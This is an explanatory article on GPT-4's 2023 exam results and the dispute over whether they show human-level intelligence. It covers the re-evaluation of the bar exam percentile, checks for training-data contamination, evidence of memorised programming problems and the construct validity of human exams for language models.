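# GPT-4's Exam Scores and the Question of Human-Level Intelligence

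## GPT-4's exam results and the argument built on them

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model that then ran the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI also published a table of GPT-4's results on exams meant for people, including the American bar exam for lawyers, university admission tests, school subject exams, science olympiads and sommelier tests. GPT-4 matched or beat most human candidates on many of these exams. Some readers concluded that a machine had reached human-level intelligence and could soon take over professional work. Critics replied that exam scores could not show this. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it, but people still cite test scores as evidence of general ability,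 and the GPT-4 case is a well-documented example of that argument.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's training text came from public sources such as the internet and from licensed collections, and most of it dates from before September 2021. According to OpenAI's launch post, it also included right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and weak and strong reasoning. A network with only this training continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow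 a question with an answer or with something far from what the user wanted.

The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains this network to answer requests. Contractors write example answers for it to imitate and rank several of its own answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and its predictions serve as a reward signal for further training of the network.

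This second stage seems to have contributed little to the exam results. When OpenAI tested the model on the multiple-choice papers, it averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. GPT-4 therefore acquired its ability to pass exams mostly by learning to predict text, and both sides of the later dispute accept this. To sceptics, it suggests that GPT-4 is a very good imitator of exam answers. Others reply that predicting the next line of a correct solution may require something close to working the solution out. Scores on some individual papers changed more than the average, with AP Microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7% and AP Chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7%. But the microeconomics paper had 30 multiple-choice questions, so its drop amounts to four questions, and differences of that size on one exam mean little.

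OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, its hardware or how the company had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore could not check for themselves whether the training text contained exam questions.

### How the model sat the exams

OpenAI used recent official past papers where they were public and otherwise bought practice exams from 2022–2023 study books. For multiple-choice papers, each new question came after a few solved problems from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct letter. The published template for AP Art History has five. GPT-4 wrote out an explanation before choosing a letter, a technique known as chain of thought. For most exams, the researchers adjusted their method on one practice paper and then ran GPT-4 once on the paper used for its score.

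GPT-4 answered each free-response question once, from a plain instruction. For formal essays, the researchers included a high-scoring sample essay in the prompt to keep the model's answer from being too brief, and one or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the result. OpenAI marked the remaining answers for technical content, following the official rubrics. The legal-software company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre tested GPT-4 on the bar exam separately.

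Some of these conditions were easier than those a human candidate faces. When a free-response question included a diagram, staff described it in words, so the model did not have to interpret the image. The prompts also included worked examples, but a human candidate has usually done dozens of practice questions, so it is hard to say which had the greater advantage. The answers also came from different snapshots (dated, fixed versions) of GPT-4. The multiple-choice answers came from a snapshot of 1 March 2023, the free-response answers from one of 23 February, and the biology olympiad answers from one of December 2022.

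The team then converted GPT-4's raw marks to the scales used for human test-takers. For the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American test for graduate-school applicants, it multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so 33 right out of 40 on the quantitative section gave 163. For Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit and which are graded from 1 to 5, it used score calculators from a public study site. It took percentiles from published distributions of human scores.

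### An uneven set of scores

The table below shows some of the results OpenAI published. A percentile is the share of human test-takers who scored at or below a given score. It is shown as a range where many people receive the same grade.

| Exam | GPT-4 | Percentile | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90th | 213 (about 10th) |
| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 | about 99th | 154 (about 63rd) |
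| USA Biology Olympiad, semifinal | 87 / 150 | 99th–100th | 43 (31st–33rd) |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85th–100th | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 163 | about 88th | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43rd–59th | 1 (0th–7th) |
| AMC 12 (school maths contest) | 60 / 150 | 45th–66th | 30 (4th–8th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 2 (8th–22nd) |
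| AMC 10 (the same, younger pupils) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 | below 5th | 260 (below 5th) |
| Leetcode, hard problems | 3 / 45 | none given | 0 / 45 |

GPT-4's bar exam percentile made the headlines, though a later re-evaluation disputed it. Less attention went to the model's lowest scores. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 answered five of 25 questions correctly, the average result of guessing blindly among the contest's five options. For Codeforces, a site that runs timed programming contests, OpenAI simulated each of ten recent contests a hundred times and allowed ten attempts per problem. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations. On Leetcode, a site of programming exercises, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

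The table only partly supports the idea that GPT-4 does well on exams that test knowledge and badly on those that test reasoning. The LSAT requires little recall of facts, and GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile on it. It did badly on English Literature, which isn't a mathematical exam, mostly because of its essays. It got 73% on the multiple-choice part and 39% of the points on the free-response part. More surprisingly, GPT-4 did better on the AMC contest for older pupils than on the one for younger pupils. Each contest has only 25 questions, and OpenAI had to estimate the human percentiles from the previous year's contests, so chance could explain a good part of the difference.

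GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was as uneven as its scores. OpenAI estimated that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam and GPT-4 at about the 90th, but GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing or either AP English exam. AI chatbots have improved considerably since then, and in January 2026 the University of Sydney (2026) reported that they scored above 90% on popular tests.

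### What OpenAI claimed and what it disclaimed

OpenAI's own claim was narrower than the reactions to it. In the abstract, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The limitations section gives some of the reasons for the gap. GPT-4 invented facts and presented them as true, a fault that researchers call hallucination. It made simple reasoning errors that, in OpenAI's words, "do not seem to comport with competence across so many domains". It could accept obviously false statements from a user, and it did not take care to double-check its work where a mistake was likely.

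One published example is a multiple-choice question about the surname of a guitarist and rock singer, "son of an actor", whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 picked Presley, who fits the description except that his father was not an actor. The right answer was Perkins.

Two of the limitations bear directly on employment. The first is that GPT-4 did not learn from experience. Its parameters were fixed after training, so a correction in one conversation had no effect on the next. An employee who could not remember instructions from one day to the next would be a poor replacement for anyone, whatever their exam results. The standard version could also consider only 8,192 tokens at a time. The second limitation is that RLHF made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to which answers needed checking. Its confidence in an answer roughly matched its chance of being right before RLHF, but the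 match was noticeably worse in the version people used.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also kept expectations low. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reports that on launch day he called the model "still flawed, still limited" and said it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. Fortune (2023) also quoted him as saying, "We don't have an actual AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

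OpenAI was less modest about jobs. In the safety document attached to the technical report, it said that GPT-4 or its successors might automate certain jobs, and that over time it expected an effect even on work that requires years of education, such as legal services. This forecast about the labour market depends partly on applications that other firms would build on the model, and it is not a claim that GPT-4 could replace human intelligence.

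### From the scores to replacement

Getting from the table to that conclusion takes at least five premises.

1. The scores are accurate. GPT-4 really did as well as OpenAI reported, on questions it had not already met in training, and the percentiles compare it with the right group of people.
2. The exams measure in a model what they measure in people. If a high bar exam score is a sign of legal reasoning in a law graduate, it is a sign of legal reasoning in GPT-4.
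3. The ability survives changes to the problems. With new names, new numbers or a rearranged question that calls for the same kind of solution, the model still solves it.
4. The ability extends to unfamiliar tasks, for which neither the training data nor the exam offers a close model.
5. Whoever has the ability can do the work. Nothing else that the job requires is missing.

The conclusion is that GPT-4 could replace human intelligence.

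Nobody spells out these premises for human candidates, because ordinary experience supports most of them. Someone who can solve a problem about trains can normally solve the same problem about buses, and licensing bodies do not check this. The second premise has had more formal attention. According to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a computing society, test makers try out candidate questions on samples of people and keep the ones that separate stronger from weaker candidates. That procedure shows that the exam works on people, but it does not guarantee that the exam works on a test-taker that arrives at its answers in some other way.

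Errors in some premises also damage the argument more than errors in others. If the bar exam percentile is 20 points too high, the first premise needs a correction, and the argument is weakened but does not fail. If GPT-4 cannot handle unfamiliar tasks at all, the argument for replacing people in general fails, although one could still argue for replacing them in routine work. The conclusion can also be read narrowly or broadly. The fifth premise is far easier to defend if "replace human intelligence" means writing a paralegal's document summaries than if it means doing anything a person does with their mind.

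Hardly anyone put forward the whole chain. OpenAI asserted the first premise, citing a check for exam questions in the training data that it considered reassuring, but stopped well short of the conclusion. Researchers at Microsoft went further and described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AGI, though they relied more on their own trials of the model than on the exam table. The step to replacement appeared mainly in the public reaction. Worldcrunch ran a commentary from Paris that described everyone as panicking over the bar exam. It blamed the exam, arguing that a machine will naturally do well when the challenge is to apply learned knowledge. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported that the model's poor result in English literature had relieved people who feared for their jobs. Both the panic and the relief treat an exam result as a measure of which human abilities a machine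 can take over, so both need the second and fifth premises.

The Quint also reported a defence of the scores from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He responded to the complaint that GPT-4 was cheating by drawing on internet text, saying that it still had to process that text and apply theories to the question. This is a fair objection to the idea that the model simply looked answers up, but it doesn't show how far GPT-4 could apply theories to unfamiliar types of question.

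### A weak denial and a strong one

People who rejected the conclusion often meant either a weak denial, that the scores do not establish it, or a strong one, that GPT-4 lacked general reasoning whatever it scored. One unsupported premise in the argument is enough to justify the weak denial, but the strong denial needs separate evidence about the model. Inflated scores, for instance, would show that the exam table is a poor guide without showing that GPT-4 could not reason. A clear case of GPT-4 reasoning through a new kind of problem would count heavily against the strong denial but barely affect the weak one.

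Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stated the weak denial well in VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4*. He argued that we should not read much into exam performance without evidence that it carries over to real-world tasks. He considered bar exams an especially bad guide because they overemphasise subject knowledge and underemphasise practical skills that are hard to measure with a standardised test. He preferred evidence from studies of professionals who use language models in their jobs, and guessed at the time that the models were "much more likely to augment professionals than replace them". His argument does not depend on GPT-4 being a weak model, which helps explain why people still make it about much better ones. The University of Sydney article of 2026 applies it to Humanity's Last Exam, a later benchmark whose makers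 removed every question that an AI could already answer, and argues that benchmarks measure task performance rather than intelligence.

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) comes close to the strong denial. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a brain that receives all its experience from a computer and so has no contact with the things its words name. On this view, language models are in the same position because they learn only from text. The paper attributes the scores in the exam table to cramming, meaning memorising by repetition, and says that the model "has not learned how to perform reasoning". Its main evidence is a comparison across exams. On maths questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, GPT-4 scored 89.6% against a human average of 66%. On multiple-choice maths from the Gaokao, the Chinese equivalent, it scored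 49.0% against a human average of 73%, and on fill-in-the-blank maths it scored 16.1% against the same average. It also did well in Gaokao history and poorly in Gaokao physics, as one would expect if it had crammed.

The figures are evidence that GPT-4's ability was uneven and that a table of American exams overstated it, but they are weaker evidence that it did not reason. The SAT and the Gaokao differ in language and difficulty as well as in how much practice material is online, so the comparison cannot show that cramming caused the gap. The results that Ma and colleagues reproduce also include separate scores for parts of the LSAT. GPT-4 scored 31.7% on the analytical puzzles and 84.5% on the logical reasoning questions, which ask a candidate to find the flaw or hidden assumption in a short argument. The human average was 56% on both. The logical reasoning score counts against the view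 that GPT-4 had not learned to reason at all.

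## Whether the scores were accurate

The first premise, that the scores are accurate, could be false in two ways. OpenAI might have compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of human candidates, or GPT-4 might have reproduced answers from its training data. Researchers call it "contamination" when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them.

### The source of the 90th percentile

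Half of the Uniform Bar Exam score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. The most common pass mark is 270, so GPT-4 passed comfortably if those scores are right.

It is harder to say how many test takers GPT-4 outscored, because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gives no source for its figure of about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez looked for a source in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023). The best candidate he found was a footnote that mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. It appeared in a draft paper by the team that ran the exam for OpenAI, who were the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito and two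 colleagues from Casetext. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the sitting was the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. Illinois had its own, similar exam at the time and published percentile charts for it, which candidates in other states used to estimate their standing. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

The problem is that most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than people taking it for the first time. Reuters reported that in Illinois, 68% of candidates passed the most recent July exam and only 43% passed in February. A score higher than 90% of February scores is therefore higher than a much smaller share of July scores.

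### The same score against other candidates

Martínez compared GPT-4's marks with three other groups. The table gives his estimates of its percentile in each, next to the February figures.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
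| Those who passed | about 45th–48th | about 69th | about 15th |

He then looked up GPT-4's total in the latest July chart from Illinois. But July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, who average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. No official chart covers first-timers alone, so he estimated one.

Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve defined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The examiners publish a mean of 143.8 for first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Because they also scale the written marks to give both halves about the same mean, Martínez doubled the figure to get 287.6 for the whole exam.

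He got the spread from a pass rate. On a bell curve, the share of candidates who fail fixes how many standard deviations the pass mark lies from the mean, a number that statisticians call z. If x is the pass mark and µ the mean, the standard deviation is

σ = (x − µ) / z.

To estimate the distribution of scores, Martínez used the pass mark and pass rate of New York, which has more candidates than any other state. His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is about the 62nd percentile if scores are normally distributed.

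To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed all scores below 270 from the curve and ranked the model again. He gives the result as about the 48th percentile in his abstract and about the 45th in his results section. The lower number fits his method better. On his curve, about 30% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below 298, GPT-4's score, so 32 of every 70 who passed, or roughly 45%, scored below GPT-4. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of language models on the same exam, also repeats the lower figure.

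These estimates are rough because the calculation combines a national mean with the pass rate of one state, whose candidates may not be typical. The 15th percentile for the written half is also probably somewhat too low. Martínez got it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, half of the usual pass mark. But the exam adds the two halves together, so someone with 130 on the essays and 145 on the multiple-choice paper passes. His comparison therefore leaves out the weakest writers among those who passed.

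First-time candidates are a fair comparison group for judging whether GPT-4 could do the exam as well as a person. People who passed are a better group for judging whether it could replace lawyers, since those who failed cannot practise. GPT-4 was close to average in this second group overall, but poor on the written half. That is well short of the top tenth but still striking for a program, and Martínez acknowledges how much GPT-4 had improved. He estimated that GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, lower than the 10th percentile that OpenAI had reported.

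### Whether 298 was the right score

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being accurate. Martínez tested the multiple-choice part of it by repeating the experiment with official questions from an authorised seller. Katz's team had run GPT-4 18 times, varying the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Martínez ran it 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, compared with 75.7% for Katz's team, so the multiple-choice score was accurate.

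He also found that the score depended on the prompt and settings. GPT-4 averaged 70.9% when he put only the words "Please answer the following question" before each problem, and 79.5% when he gave it several solved examples and used the best settings from his earlier runs. Among people who passed, those scores fall at about the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half. Elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do, mattered here at least as much as the choice of comparison group. Better elicitation would have given GPT-4 a higher score than the one OpenAI published.

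*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on 20 questions of the same kind. The model answered 15 correctly, which was no better than GPT-4 had done, but 20 questions are too few to show whether it was better or worse than GPT-4.

Martínez trusted the written score less. Official graders use a detailed rubric for each essay and train by marking the same 30 essays blind until they agree on what each mark means. The members of Katz's team who marked GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they reported no such training or rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose examiners say only that the writers passed. Nobody outside the examining board knows what marks those answers received, so they are a poor basis for giving GPT-4 a precise score.

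The graders also knew at first which essays came from GPT-4. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same or higher marks. This makes deliberate or unconscious generosity less likely, although the independent lawyers had no official rubric either, as far as the team reported. Small errors would matter for the percentile, since Martínez calculated that a written score 9 points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on the written half. But GPT-4 would have had to lose more than 28 points to fail, so the claim that it passed is fairly safe.

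Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and thought it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Law students may have learned less during the pandemic, and if so, GPT-4 would have ranked higher against later candidates. Both points have some merit, but neither resolves the objection about February candidates, who were weaker even before the pandemic. Both sides agreed that any percentile is uncertain without official data, but Martínez has a much stronger case on the choice of comparison group.

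### The search for exam questions in the training data

A correct mark can still mislead if the model has seen the question before. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had met a minority of the exam problems in training, and it tried to measure the effect. For each exam it did the following:

1. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training documents, leaving only letters and digits.
2. It picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter than that.
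3. If any of the three stretches appeared in a training document, it counted the question as contaminated.
4. It scored the exam again without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two results.

This method finds exact copies but easily misses reworded questions. Suppose an exam contains this invented question: "Priya agreed in writing to sell her van to Tom for $7,500. Before delivery, a fire wrecked the van. Can Tom recover damages from Priya?" Suppose also that a website in the training data has this question and a full answer: "Dana agreed in writing to sell her boat to Luis for $9,000. Before delivery, a storm sank the boat. Can Luis recover damages from Dana?" The legal problem is the same, and a model that had memorised the answer about the boat could reuse it almost word for word. But once spaces and symbols are removed, the longest string the two questions share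 is 25 characters. No 50-character string can match, so the check would count the exam question as clean.

OpenAI acknowledged that its search could miss a match because of small differences in wording or format. It also acknowledged that the search could flag a question whose answer GPT-4 had never seen, because it checked the question and any accompanying text but ignored the answer. This probably happened often with literature and history papers, which tend to ask about published texts that may be widely available online even when the exam board's questions about them are not. OpenAI did not run the check on the much smaller dataset used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular exam question.

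Leaving out the questions that the check flagged raised GPT-4's scores on some exams and lowered them on others. On the LSAT, the check flagged 39 of 100 questions. GPT-4 got 64% of those right and 84% of the rest, and its estimated score rose from 163 to 169 when OpenAI left the flagged questions out. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 60.0%. But the check had flagged 45 of the 55 questions, so the 60% is based on only ten questions, and one more right answer would have made it 70%. The check also flagged all three essay questions, which left OpenAI without enough clean material to work out a grade.

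Across all the exams, the differences were mostly small, and accuracy on clean questions was higher about as often as it was lower. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. These results are reasonable evidence against the simplest suspicion, that GPT-4 got its grades by reciting exact copies of the exams. They can't rule out help from paraphrased questions, which the check would have counted as clean.

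The LSAT result also shows a weakness in comparing flagged questions with clean ones. Having seen a question before should not make it harder, so the flagged LSAT questions were probably harder for some other reason, or GPT-4 was unlucky on them. If flagged questions can be harder, the averages could hide some benefit from memory. A fair test needs new questions that are as difficult as the old ones.

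OpenAI's check found no contamination for the bar exam. Some critics of its method thought that Casetext and Stanford might have used a newly written exam. Martínez's account of the materials suggests that the multiple-choice half was not new, since he and Katz's team both used official questions that the examiners had already released. Those questions were on sale, not freely available online, so GPT-4 is less likely to have trained on them, though it still could have.

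### Performance on new questions

Programming contests are a natural way to test whether GPT-4 had memorized answers, because each problem has a publication date. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor used them in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They cited a finding by Horace He, a software engineer, that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 in Codeforces' easiest category, but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4, whose training data mostly ends in September 2021, regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but solved none from after 12 September.

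Contest problems might have become harder over the years, which could explain part of He's result, but they are unlikely to have become much harder in a single week. Narayanan and Kapoor also found more direct evidence of memorization. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the contest's round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

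GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems are the clearest sign of memorisation in the dispute, but memorisation did not inflate the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's exam table, because OpenAI had used recent contests. That rating was very low, averaging 392, although GPT-4 reached around 1,300 in its best contest, so it could solve some new problems. The other exams are more of a concern because their questions cannot be dated as precisely, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that OpenAI had kept all of them out of the training data. They called OpenAI's check for this "superficial and sloppy" and recommended measuring how close two questions are in meaning, but they admitted that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

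*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a harder exam, the JEE Advanced, which selects engineering students for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers built a benchmark called JEEBench from eight years of the exam. GPT-4 could not have seen the 2023 questions, because they came out on 4 June 2023 and the researchers tested a snapshot of the model from March. It scored 49 out of 229 marks on the 2023 questions without images, which scales to 77 out of the full 360. The top 20% of human candidates scored about 70 or more and the top 10% about 97 or more, so the researchers placed GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

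Two features of the method favoured GPT-4. The researchers left out the 37 questions with images, and the projection assumes that GPT-4 would have done equally well on them. If it had scored zero on them, its total would have been 49 out of 360, well below the mark for the top 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer each question eight times and combined the answers, which no human candidate can do.

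The researchers also helped GPT-4 with guessing. The exam deducts marks for wrong multiple-choice answers, and GPT-4 was bad at deciding when to leave a question blank. When the researchers explained the marking scheme and allowed it to skip questions, its total on eight years of multiple-choice questions fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. So they kept an option only if it appeared in enough of GPT-4's eight answers. They chose the threshold using exam papers from 2016 to 2021. On the 2022 and 2023 papers, it raised GPT-4's combined marks only from 69 to 72, so this adjustment had little effect on the percentile.

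Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the JEE result. GPT-4 scored 0.338 out of 1 on the 2023 questions and 0.396 on the older ones. Leaked questions may explain some of that gap, but Arora and colleagues point out that certain earlier papers were easier. They also checked GPT-4's working on 100 problems. It answered about 27 correctly, and 20 of those also had a correct explanation. GPT-4 therefore sometimes earned marks for correct answers despite faulty reasoning, even on questions it could not have memorised.

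The most careful comparison of old and new questions involves much easier material. GSM8k is a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, with problems such as how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends letters to two friends twice a week. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. The new set, called GSM1k, matched GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes averaged 4.07 on the old set and 4.36 on the new one. Another group, shown one new problem among four old ones, picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

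Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, with the largest drop, 8 percentage points, in a small model called Yi-6B-Chat. GPT-4 got 91.1% on the old set and 92.3% on the new one, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o did about equally well on both, with 93.1% and 92.9%. This is a strong result for GPT-4, because OpenAI had deliberately included part of GSM8k's practice material in its training and had warned that its 92.0% score on the benchmark was partly due to this. The practice evidently taught GPT-4 something it could use on problems it had never seen. But the new problems closely resemble the old ones, so GSM1k shows that GPT-4 had learned to solve this kind of problem but little about how it would do on unfamiliar kinds.

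GSM1k also showed only a loose link between contamination and inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the old test, a rough sign of having trained on it. Models more likely to generate that text tended to have larger score drops on the new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having memorised the questions. The researchers suspected that some of its training feedback had leaked information about the correct chains of reasoning. Other models had a few test problems in their training data, but their scores did not drop on the new ones.

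The Codeforces and GSM1k results can be reconciled if memory matters most for problems that a model can't otherwise solve. Having seen a problem before added little in school arithmetic, which GPT-4 could already do, but it accounted for most of the model's success on older contest programming problems, because GPT-4 could otherwise solve hardly any of them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the same explanation for the arithmetic results. On this view, leaked questions would have helped GPT-4 most on exam questions at the edge of its ability, which are also the ones that separate a good grade from an average one.

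### Contamination in later benchmarks

Contamination has remained a problem for much stronger models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real issues in 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. For a year and a half, AI companies used it as a standard measure of progress, and the best score reached 80.9%. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark.

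One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3, one of its own models, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. These faults make models look worse than they are, because a correct solution can fail.

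The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question three others about the tasks: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the description. Gemini reproduced parts of both when given only a task's identification number. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's test with Codeforces titles, this method doesn't require access to the training data. It can reveal knowledge that a search for exact copies would miss, but it doesn't show how many points a model gained from that knowledge.

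OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, and this contamination can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that the software had added a setting of that name in about the right version. A solver with no memory of the project would probably have failed.

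OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, as in the older benchmark, while others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. By then the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

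## What an exam measures in a person and in a language model

Even if GPT-4 earned every mark that OpenAI reported, on questions it had never seen, the argument for human-level intelligence depends on a second premise, that those marks mean the same for a model as for a person. This is a matter of what psychologists call construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability people use it to measure. They developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly to check the test result.

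*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For the bar exam, one could check whether the questions cover all the important parts of legal work, whether high scorers later do better as lawyers, and whether scores correlate more with other tests of legal reasoning than with tests of unrelated abilities. The answers depend on who takes the test as well as on its questions. An English vocabulary test measures verbal ability reasonably well in people who grew up speaking English, but poorly in people who started learning it last year.

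### Why exams work on people

The bar exam's 200 multiple-choice questions are a tiny sample of the problems a lawyer might meet. Two facts about people make it reasonable to draw broad conclusions from so few questions.

People have limited time to study, and they forget much of what they read, so they can't memorise an answer to every question that might come up. The easiest way to pass is to learn the rules and practise applying them. A candidate who does this can also solve many problems that the exam left out.

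Human abilities also tend to go together. People with better verbal skills tend to have better spatial skills and better memories. Researchers usually measure this by the correlation between two sets of scores, which is 0 when they have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), different tests of human mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. There are many exceptions, but someone who does well on an exam is still more likely to be good at things it did not test.

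Exams are imperfect measures of people too. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, an MIT Technology Review article, points out that they favour candidates who are good at exams. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites research on coaching for IQ tests, which found that people who practise parts of a test score higher on it, but that their scores then predict their performance on other tasks less well.

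GPT-4 trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it had far more preparation than any coached candidate. The argument from limited study time therefore does not apply to it. Researchers have separately compared many models to see whether their abilities are correlated, as people's are.

### Two candidates with the same score

Two candidates, Anna and Boris, might each answer 150 of the 200 questions correctly. Anna spent three months learning the rules of law. Boris has memorised 50,000 past questions, and for each new one he gives the answer to the most similar question he remembers. If they sat the exam again next year, they would probably get similar scores, because bar exam questions resemble one another. But if a client had a dispute about a technology that did not exist when the past papers came out, Anna could try to work out how the old rules apply, while Boris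 could only give the answer to some older problem.

Examiners don't worry about candidates like Boris because no one could memorize 50,000 questions. Reading each one once, at five minutes per question, would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and a person would forget most of them. A language model doesn't have this difficulty, so examiners can't ignore the possibility that GPT-4 has memorized the questions.

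Someone who studied that many worked questions might also learn the rules, and GPT-4 seems to have done so in school arithmetic, but much less in programming contests. A good score in another subject could come from learning the rules or from remembering similar questions, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Why professional exams may favour models

In their AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that professional exams are especially likely to flatter a language model. Their argument has roughly these steps:

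1. Memorisation is a matter of degree. Even if a model has not seen a particular question, its training text is so large that it has seen questions quite close to it.
2. A model that has seen close examples can get by with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs.
3. A good score is therefore not evidence that the model has the deeper reasoning skills that people need for the exam and later use at work.
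4. Professional exams, and the bar exam in particular, also give too much weight to knowledge of the subject and too little to practical skills.
5. Knowledge of the subject is what language models are good at.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's exam results tell us very little about how a model would handle the problems that professionals face. They credited the linguist Emily Bender with pointing out that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when a machine takes them, meaning that the tests may not measure the same abilities in a machine as in a person.

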